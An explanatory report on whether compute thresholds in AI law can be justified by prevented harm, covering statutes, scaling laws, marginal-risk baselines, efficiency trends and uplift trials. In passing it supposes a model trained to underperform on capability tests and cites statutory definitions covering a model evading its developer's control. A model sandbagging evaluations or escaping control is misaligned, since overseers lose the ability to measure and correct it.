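# Can compute governance be justified by the harms it would prevent? The evidence and the dispute over what counts

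## What compute governance is, and what justifying it by prevented harm requires

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through "compute", meaning the computing power that developers use to build and run it and the chips that supply that power. A government might require companies to report their largest training runs, stop the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, or limit the size of training runs. The usual justification is that such rules would prevent harm. The argument is that more compute produces more capable models, and more capable models make certain disasters more likely, so a state that controls compute can make those disasters less likely. Each step is a factual claim that evidence can support or undermine.

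A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The thresholds in current law are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If one data-center chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 20,000 such chips needs about 145 days to reach 10^26. Producing one answer with a trained model (inference) takes far less compute than training it, but models produce so many answers that inference uses more of the world's AI compute than training does.

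AI also depends on data, algorithms and trained models, so regulating chips in particular needs a reason. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four. First, outsiders can detect large clusters, which hold tens of thousands of chips, draw up to dozens of megawatts and fill buildings the size of several football fields. Second, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Third, inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Fourth, very few firms make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and in 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center GPU design. Algorithms are harder to control because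 they are not physical objects. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

Sastry and colleagues name several limits to this. An owner can hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite picture does not show what its computers are doing. A limit that matters more for this report is that a trained model is a file, which people can copy, share or steal and then run on relatively few chips. Control over compute is therefore strongest before and during training and weakens once a model is in circulation.

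### The four main instruments

A reporting threshold imposes duties on the developer of any model whose training compute exceeds a stated figure. The developer may have to notify a regulator, publish a safety plan or hand over test results. The US executive order of October 2023 also set a threshold for hardware, requiring companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second.

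Customer checks, or "know your customer" rules, require cloud providers to verify the identity of anyone who rents a large amount of compute and to report the use. Most AI developers rent their chips remotely, chiefly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a regulator can learn little about who trains on the chips from knowing who owns them. The 2023 order included such a rule for foreign customers. Sastry and colleagues explain that its proponents had wanted it partly to close a gap in export controls, since a company barred from buying a chip could otherwise rent one.

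Export controls forbid the sale of certain hardware to certain countries. In October 2022, the United States barred companies from selling Chinese organizations the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment for making them. It revised the rules a year later. The controls target data-center chips and exclude consumer products such as gaming chips. Whether they work is disputed, and the policy is still changing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to write stricter controls into the year-end defense bill.

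A cap limits the compute that a single training run may use, and a pause halts runs above some size. Both remain mostly proposals. Sastry and colleagues list two ways to build such limits into hardware. One restricts the networking between chips so that nobody can connect enough of them to exceed the cap, and the other requires several parties to consent before a risky run can start. They disagreed about which such mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

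Reporting duties and customer checks are process rules. They require a company to register, document, test or report, but they don't forbid any model or use. Export controls and caps are substantive rules, which limit what a company may build or sell. Justifying each kind requires different evidence, because a process rule usually costs less but prevents harm only if somebody learns something from the report and acts on it.

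### The thresholds in law

Four measures have set the terms of the debate.

| Measure | Training compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Duties on these models apply since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26, including later fine-tuning | In force since January 2026 |
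| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | More than 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its provider to test it and reduce its risks. The provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The American threshold is ten times higher, and no publicly known model had reached it when Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024.

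California and New York put their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law originally selected companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed that version on December 19, 2025, and an amended one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

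Federal law could still override both state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating AI development and set federal duties using almost the same definition of catastrophe as California's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). By late November, no federal statute had displaced the state laws. Trahan was by then proposing to preserve any state law that protected people more than the federal bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

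The definition of catastrophe deserves a close reading, because it fixes which prevented harms these laws are about. A "catastrophic risk" in SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 51 serious injuries suffice. The harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of the following:

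- gives expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would, if a human did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's amended bill, S. 8828, repeats this wording and adds that a fall in share value does not count as damage to property. The December 2025 version used the term "critical harm" and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's term.

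The phrase "single incident" narrows the definition considerably. A million separate AI-assisted frauds at $2,000 each would cost $2 billion but fall outside it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) ran into the same mismatch in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* when they tried to estimate the yearly harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. A yearly total can pass $1 billion many times over without any one event coming near that amount.

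These statutes use training compute to determine which developers must comply, and their definitions of harm to determine which risks those developers must assess. Neither legislature found that models above 10^26 FLOP pose a catastrophic risk. California's lawmakers recorded a "concern" that advanced systems could. They added that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose such risks in future. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, but it is not required to do the same for the definition of catastrophic risk.

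### From compute to harm

The argument from prevented harm depends on a chain of events. A developer uses more training compute and gets a more capable model. Somebody gains access to the capability through a public service, a download, a theft or a job at the developer. That person attempts an attack, or the model causes an accident that nobody intended. The attempt or accident gets past any existing defenses and harms people.

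Any link can be weak while the others hold. Someone can accept that more compute makes models more capable and still doubt that many people want to release a pathogen, or that those who do lack only the knowledge a chatbot could supply. The accident branch requires a failure of oversight and a model that acts with some independence, but no malicious person. Evidence about one link is also weak evidence about the next. A high score on a virology test is evidence about a model's capability, but not about how many attacks people will attempt.

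A complete chain would show that the capability causes harm, but not that a particular rule reduces it. A rule prevents harm only if both are true. In a hypothetical example, misuse of AI causes $10 billion of harm a year, and a rule reaches the developers whose models account for half of it. The safeguards these developers add because of the rule stop a fifth of the attacks made with their models, but half of the attackers who are stopped switch to a model outside the rule and do as much damage there. The rule then prevents 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or $0.5 billion a year, which is 5% of the harm. That might be enough to justify a cheap reporting duty but far too little to justify an expensive ban.

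The four properties of chips mainly affect whether a state could enforce a rule. Sastry and colleagues say that ease of control does not make control necessary, and they argue for necessity separately. They conclude that the most severe risks require rules on developing AI as well as on using it, although regulators police only the use of most products. They argue that a copy of a model runs on so little hardware that nobody could find every use, and that criminals or hostile states who steal a model will ignore rules on its use. Some harms also spread far beyond the place where the model runs, as when someone uses it to design a pathogen and shares the design.

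This is a reasonable argument about where to intervene, if the severe risks are real. It doesn't establish how much harm a compute rule would prevent, and the same paper lists several ways such a rule could fall short. Better algorithms may make a dangerous capability achievable with less compute than the threshold. Narrow models trained on little compute, for instance in biology, may themselves be dangerous. Buyers may smuggle chips, or a country cut off from them may learn to make its own.

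### Marginal risk and counterfactual uplift

People made weapons, broke into computers and defrauded each other before language models existed. Justifying compute governance by the harm it would prevent therefore requires a measure of marginal risk, which is the risk that a technology adds to the risk existing tools already create. Counting every harm in which AI played a part would overstate it. Counterfactual uplift applies the same idea to one person and one task. It is how much more successful the person is with the model than they would have been with the tools and help otherwise available.

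Suppose that 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 15 in 100 complete it with a search engine and a chatbot. The uplift can be described as five percentage points or as 1.5 times, which can leave very different impressions. Expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the harm of a success, so the increase in expected harm depends on the difference between the two chances, not on their ratio alone. A rise from one chance in a million to three in a million is a threefold uplift, but it adds little expected harm unless attempts are very numerous or a success is enormously destructive.

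*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing marginal risk. The procedure is designed to compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models and with older technology such as web search. It can be applied fairly easily to other models. The steps for targeted email fraud would be as follows.

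1. Identify the threat: who attacks whom, and by what means. Here, fraudsters send tailored messages to employees to obtain passwords.
2. Establish the existing risk. How much of this fraud happens already, without the model?
3. Establish the existing defenses, such as spam filters and browser warnings. Writing a convincing message may never have been the hard part.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk: whether messages written with the model deceive more people, or cost the fraudster less, than messages written without it.
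5. Ask how easily defenders can respond to whatever is new, for example by retraining the filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, so that a reader who rejects one can see what else falls with it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that, for several kinds of misuse, the research was insufficient to characterize the marginal risk. This lack of evidence gives no reason to think the risk is small, but anyone who claims to know that it is large has the burden of proof.

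A model's marginal risk is how much riskier the world is with the model than without it. Evaluating a law also requires comparing the world with and without the law, which gives the law's benefit. That benefit equals the marginal risk only if the law removes the model entirely and nothing takes its place.

### How the baseline decides the answer

Two careful people can agree on every measurement and still reach opposite conclusions because they compare the results with different starting points. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a dangerous task with ordinary tools. Five models then come out in turn, and each raises the success rate by 20% over the previous one.

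| Model | Success rate | Against its predecessor | Against the original tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 1.2 times | 1.20 times |
| 2 | 14.4% | 1.2 times | 1.44 times |
| 3 | 17.3% | 1.2 times | 1.73 times |
| 4 | 20.7% | 1.2 times | 2.07 times |
| 5 | 24.9% | 1.2 times | 2.49 times |

A developer who compares each model with the one before will find a modest gain every time, and can truthfully say at each release that the new model adds little. Yet the success rate with the fifth model is about 2.5 times the rate with the original tools. If a safety policy required stronger safeguards once a model doubled the success rate, comparison with the original tools would trigger them at the fourth model, while comparison with the previous model never would.

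The large developers use different baselines in their policies. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline for cyberattacks is what attackers could do "without generative AI". Anterola and colleagues compared the companies' wording and found no baseline in OpenAI's cyber thresholds.

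OpenAI's biological and chemical baseline is the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's is today's tools without generative AI. OpenAI's baseline counts every improvement since 2021 toward the gain, including better search engines and laboratory software unrelated to the model being tested. It also doesn't fully exclude generative AI, since GPT-3, an early large language model, was already in use in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline avoids both problems, but a comparison group without generative AI becomes harder to assemble every year, now that search engines put generated summaries above their results. Both baselines prevent the slow drift in the table, since neither lets recent models become part of the baseline. However, OpenAI's policy also considers marginal risk relative to what other developers have released, which brings back some of the drift.

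A threshold worded without a baseline can cover more models than intended. Anthropic's threshold for the more severe class of chemical and biological weapons is met if a model can "significantly help" capable groups make them. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 the company acknowledged that its Opus 4.7 model and many others already met this threshold on a literal reading. The company added that this reading missed the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text.

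The California and New York statutes also set a baseline, because their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore argue that the information is already in a textbook, but not that a rival's chatbot already provides it. This is closer to Google DeepMind's approach than to a comparison with the previous model. But the exclusion covers only information. A model that finds the mistake in a novice's experiment may save the novice a year while using only what a library contains. It is hard to predict whether a court would treat that help as public information or as expert-level assistance.

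The right baseline depends on the decision. An estimate of how much language models as a whole have added to the danger should measure from the original tools, which gives 15 percentage points in the example above. The same figure applies to a legislature that could have acted before the first model came out. But once thousands of people have the fourth model on their own computers, somebody deciding whether to release the fifth can prevent only the last four points, because no rule on new training runs will remove those copies.

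## Whether training compute predicts capability and risk

Compute thresholds make sense only if models trained with more compute are generally more capable and more dangerous. Both sides accept that some such relationship exists, but they disagree about how strong it is, whether it holds among the most capable models at any given time, and how long a threshold written into a statute will continue to track capability and risk.

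### The case for compute as a proxy

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as the best available starting point for regulators. They reason that training compute correlates with a model's loss, loss with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Loss measures prediction error. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the piece that comes next.

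The link between compute and loss has the best support. Researchers have trained models of many sizes and fitted curves, known as scaling laws, to the results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, build on one of the standard versions:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and D is the amount of training text. The other symbols are constants estimated from data. E is the error that would remain however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with more compute can raise N, D or both, which shrinks the last two terms. Training a model ten times larger on ten times as much text takes a hundred times the compute and, if both exponents are 0.3, halves the removable part of the error. The returns diminish, but predictably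 enough for a company to plan around them.

Lower loss usually brings better performance on practical tasks, though Heim and Koessler admit that this link is imprecise. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although performance on some of those tasks improved again with further scaling. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly. Some of this suddenness may come from the scoring, since a mathematics test that accepts only exact answers gives a model no credit for getting closer.

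Capability predicts risk even less well than compute predicts capability, because harm also depends on attackers, defenses and institutions. People rely more heavily on capable models, so an accident can do more harm, but these models may also fail less often. Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

Heim and Koessler defend the use of compute mostly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before starting it, but nobody can test a model until it exists. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. It also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. At 2024 rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. Compute is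 also hard to manipulate, because a company that cuts its training compute while keeping the same methods gets a worse model. A company facing a capability test, by contrast, can choose favorable tests or train the model to underperform on them.

Even so, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as an initial filter. A company that crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results, rather than the FLOP count, should then determine which safety measures it must keep.

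*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares compute thresholds with two other kinds and orders the three by how far each is from actual harm.

| Threshold | Example | Distance from harm | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^25 FLOP in training | Farthest | Initial filter for oversight and testing |
| Capability | The model can give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Closer | Main trigger for further safety measures |
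| Risk | The model may not raise the chance of a given amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points | States the likelihood and severity of harm directly | Help in setting capability thresholds, and one consideration among several in release decisions |

A threshold is harder to apply the closer it is to harm. American aviation regulators can require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. No one can estimate the risk from an AI model nearly as confidently. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to set capability thresholds, and rely on those thresholds from day to day.

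How well training compute must predict risk depends on the kind of rule that relies on it. If a reporting rule covers a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork, but a cap at the same compute threshold would stop the model from being built.

### Hooker's objections

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks compute is too poor a proxy to use even as a filter, at least in the form legislators have chosen. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

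Hooker points to small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion, and Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B. She also tracked the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and found that the best daily scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. She credits better data, better training after the initial phase, and techniques such as letting a model look up documents, which add little or nothing to the FLOP count.

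These comparisons are imperfect evidence against compute thresholds because they compare parameters, and the laws count compute. Training a small model on a great deal of text can take as much compute as training a large model on less. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) lists about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B and about 7.7 × 10^23 for Qwen1.5-32B, which has four times as many parameters. The comparisons also involve models from different years. BLOOM came out in 2022 and Aya 23 in 2024, so part of the gap reflects what developers learned in between. That is a serious problem for a threshold that never changes, but it isn't evidence that compute fails to separate models released at the same time.

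Defenders of a compute threshold need to show only that, at any given date, the most capable general-purpose models are among those trained with the most compute. Suppose there are 1,000 models, 20 of them above the threshold, and 300 of the smaller ones outperform a badly trained large model. The threshold still works if the ten most capable models are all among the 20, but it fails if one of the ten falls below it, however well the other 999 models fit the trend. Some large models, such as BLOOM and Falcon, are unimpressive, but that is a minor problem for a regulator.

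The narrow claim holds fairly well for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and badly for one of 10^26, if the estimates below are right. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than about three times its training compute, though the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. Hackenburg and colleagues use an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, and three times that is 6.3 × 10^25. On these figures, most of the best models of the period, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, were below the 10^26 threshold in American law. The European threshold of 10^25 would have covered any that used at least half as much compute as GPT-4.

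Hooker's objection that scaling laws do not reliably predict specific abilities is harder to answer. Scaling laws forecast loss, but a legislator wants to know when a model will be able to help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. Performance on particular tasks often rises irregularly with scale, and researchers frequently fit their curves to fewer than 100 models, so small errors grow as the forecast extends beyond the data. Hooker notes exceptions such as code generation, which has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but she finds no general method for predicting which ability will appear at which scale.

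Heim and Koessler largely accept this uncertainty. In their view, regulators cover the largest models because those models might be dangerous, and the rule is meant to find out whether they are. This is a reasonable defense of a duty to report and test, but a much weaker defense of a cap, because anyone who proposes to forbid training runs above 10^26 FLOP should be able to say what becomes likely above that threshold that was unlikely at 5 × 10^25.

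Hooker also points out that none of the policies explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Heim and Koessler offer a rationale after the fact. The leading models in 2024 had used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the European threshold covered them and the American one covered only future models. This rationale relates the thresholds to other models but doesn't establish how much compute makes a model dangerous. Hooker adds that some known problems, such as toxic output and the leaking of memorized private data, do grow with scale but already appear in models far below either threshold.

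The only threshold that a government set for a particular field, the 2023 executive order's 10^23 line for biological models, showed problems early. Hooker reports that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold, and that models of this size did not appear to pose a decidedly different risk from earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training set. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure that compute thresholds suit biology. Specialized biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, the quality of their data matters more, and few studies have established scaling laws for them. The case for compute as a proxy therefore applies to general-purpose models rather than to specialized biological tools.

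### GPT-5 and what counts as training

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 extended the dispute to the most advanced models. Until then, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the series. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

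GPT-5 was nevertheless a better model than GPT-4.5. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. Their method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test, and assumes that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. It uses no information about compute, so it is a fair check on compute as a proxy for capability. GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The gain of 0.56 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is about what the frontier gained in an average year. A single number hides differences between models. Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images.

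Epoch AI's explanation is based on the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. They then found ways to train "reasoning models", which write out many steps of work before answering, and this made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods achieve the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. A developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by cutting pre-training to $20 million and still spending $2 million on post-training.

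More pre-training compute still improved models, though a change of method improved them more. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, uses the eight text-only Llama 3 models as a natural experiment. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Meta released them within eight months, so its methods changed little between them. The post uses the trend across these models to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4, given about ten times the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 matched the trend or did slightly better.

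The episode weakens one of Heim and Koessler's recommendations. They wanted regulators to count only pre-training, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months. California and New York, which count later fine-tuning, made the better choice. Heim and Koessler also doubted that post-training could make a model match one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. A saving of one order of magnitude doesn't refute them, but it comes close enough to matter because the American and European thresholds are only one order of magnitude apart.

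Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again once companies had used up these easy gains, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't check such a prediction without public figures for training compute.

Distillation makes training compute even harder to count. A developer trains a small "student" model on text produced by a larger "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. If the teacher's training compute counts toward the student's total, the student may cross a threshold that its developer could never have afforded to reach alone, but leaving it out may keep a very capable model below the threshold. A recital of the EU AI Act suggests counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, but it does not mention the compute used to train the model that generates it.

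Compute used after training can also make a model more capable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a training threshold might match those above it if its user lets it run for longer on each problem. A model at the level of GPT-4 could probably make little use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, though. No simple amendment would fix this, because a threshold that included inference would depend on how somebody uses the model, which a regulator can't know when training ends.

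This would be easier to settle if the figures were public. Hackenburg and colleagues had to list the size and training data of GPT-4o as unknown. Their compute figure for GPT-4.5 comes from industry insiders' remarks that it used ten times as much as GPT-4. Outsiders lack public estimates even of that quality for the closed frontier models of 2026, so they cannot tell whether the correlation still holds for the models where the laws most depend on it. Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on what companies report about their own compute, and that none has an independent technical means of checking it.

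### An experiment on scale and persuasion

Most evidence about scaling comes from tests that a computer can mark. Hackenburg and colleagues instead measured how far a conversation with a model changes a person's political opinions. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed the issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The typical exchange lasted nine minutes, and in a follow-up on GPT-4o more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

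To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave the same post-training, on 100,000 example conversations, to open-weight models whose training compute varied by a factor of about 5,000. In this group, each tenfold increase in compute moved opinions by a further 1.83 percentage points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Across all the models, the figure was 1.59 points. But among models post-trained by their own developers, it was only 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85), which is compatible with no effect.

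Four of the commercial models show what happened.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Effect on opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 (beta) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.05 |

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover the two models at the bottom of the table and miss the most persuasive one. The two versions of GPT-4o apparently differ only in their post-training, but the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. That is more than the 3.19 points the fitted trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute over the frontier models of the time.

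The researchers also made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, more persuasive by generating at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model rated most persuasive. The effect of its conversations rose from about 6 points to about 9, which equaled or exceeded that of the older GPT-4o. Training Llama 3.1 8B took about a fiftieth of the compute used to train GPT-4o and less than a tenth of the European threshold. However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the complete system was much larger than Llama 3.1 8B alone, and someone without access to a large model might not have achieved the same improvement.

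These results are limited evidence about the harms that compute laws address. Persuasion is not among the catastrophic risks that California and New York define, and a shift on a rating scale is not yet a harm. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few people may choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. Still, the results are unusually direct evidence about compute as a proxy. With post-training held constant, compute predicts persuasiveness well over a wide range. It predicts very little among the most advanced models, which differ less in compute and more in post-training.

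### How fast a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Better methods lower the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that initially needs 10^26 FLOP will need 10^26/g^t FLOP after t years. The requirement drops to 10^25 FLOP after log 10 / log g years, and to 10^24 FLOP after twice as long.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^25 suffices | Years until 10^24 suffices |
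|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The slowest rate in the table is the best documented. Ho and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law to them, with an added term that lets a given amount of compute achieve more each year. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold fall a year, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds to three. The interval is wide enough to matter for policy, since a tenfold fall takes 1.4 years at one end and almost four at the other.

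An older estimate for image recognition gives a slower rate. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Recent estimates based on broader tests are higher and vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2025) describe their results as higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. The direct estimates in their appendix, which they consider unreliable, range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The 6-fold, 16-fold and 60-fold rows in the table all lie within that range. They show what a legislator would face if progress were that fast, but we can't yet tell from the data which row is right.

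The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text, and covered only pre-training. Scores on mathematics or coding tests also reflect post-training, where the gains from reasoning methods came. If ordinary improvements cut the compute requirement threefold in the same year that reasoning methods cut it tenfold, the total reduction is 30-fold, but the next year's may be only threefold again. An estimate based on the first year alone would then be far above the usual rate. Distillation can also inflate estimates, because a student model looks very efficient if the compute that went into its teacher isn't counted.

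History suggests that algorithmic progress comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gain (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the single move from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, on which current language models are built. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. The gains also depended on scale, and for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, which are tiny by current standards, the total improvement might be only 20-fold. An average rate of progress measured on the largest models may therefore overstate what a small developer gains.

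Falling hardware prices reduce the cost further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the yearly improvement in compute per dollar at about 1.3 times. If a capability initially requires a $70 million run of 10^26 FLOP, then after 2.1 years of threefold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency it would require only 10^25 FLOP. That smaller run would cost $7 million at the original prices, but about $4 million at the new ones. Many more organizations could afford it, and it would fall below the American threshold.

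Most people who want a frontier capability won't need to train a model themselves. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, through open-weight models that run on a personal computer. If that is right, even a well-placed compute threshold mostly gives a government early notice of a capability, which may be only months.

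Regulators can revise their thresholds, but efficiency gains are a reason both to lower them and to raise them. Heim and Koessler explain that lowering a threshold as methods improve would keep it tied to the same level of capability, but would also extend it to startups and university groups. They add that efficiency sets only the maximum speed at which a threshold should fall. It might stay where it is or rise if defenses improve, or if tests show that models of a certain size are harmless. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider both better algorithms and more efficient hardware when it amends the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper hardware changes who can afford a training run but not what a given amount of compute can achieve.

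Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, possibly including compute, and examine the top 5% to 10%. This would keep the workload more predictable than a fixed threshold, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects will cover more models every year. But a relative rule drops a model from scrutiny once enough better ones exist. That is sensible if the worry is that some unforeseen ability will emerge at the frontier, because nobody yet understands the newest models. A model that can help someone make a pathogen, however, is just as useful for that purpose after a better one comes out, so dropping it from scrutiny would not be sensible.

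## Trials that measure how much AI helps people with biological work

A more capable model adds to the danger only if people can do more with it than without it. Researchers measure this with uplift trials, in which one group gets a language model, another does not, and both attempt the same task. The best-known trials concern biology, because people fear that a chatbot could give an untrained person help that once only a scientist could give.

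### How an uplift trial works

The researchers assign the model at random, which spreads skill and determination roughly evenly across the groups if the groups are large. If people chose for themselves, those who used AI might also be more skilled or more determined. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) describes a hacking contest in which teams made that choice themselves. Teams with AI had 3.2 times the solve rate of teams without it, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. Part of the overall gap may therefore exist because strong teams are more likely to use AI. Hack The Box, the organizer, said its findings did not establish that AI had made anyone better.

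The control group may use the internet but not AI, so the difference between the groups' results measures counterfactual uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends also testing the model alone on the task. Without that test, researchers can't tell whether people worked well with the model or merely passed on its answers.

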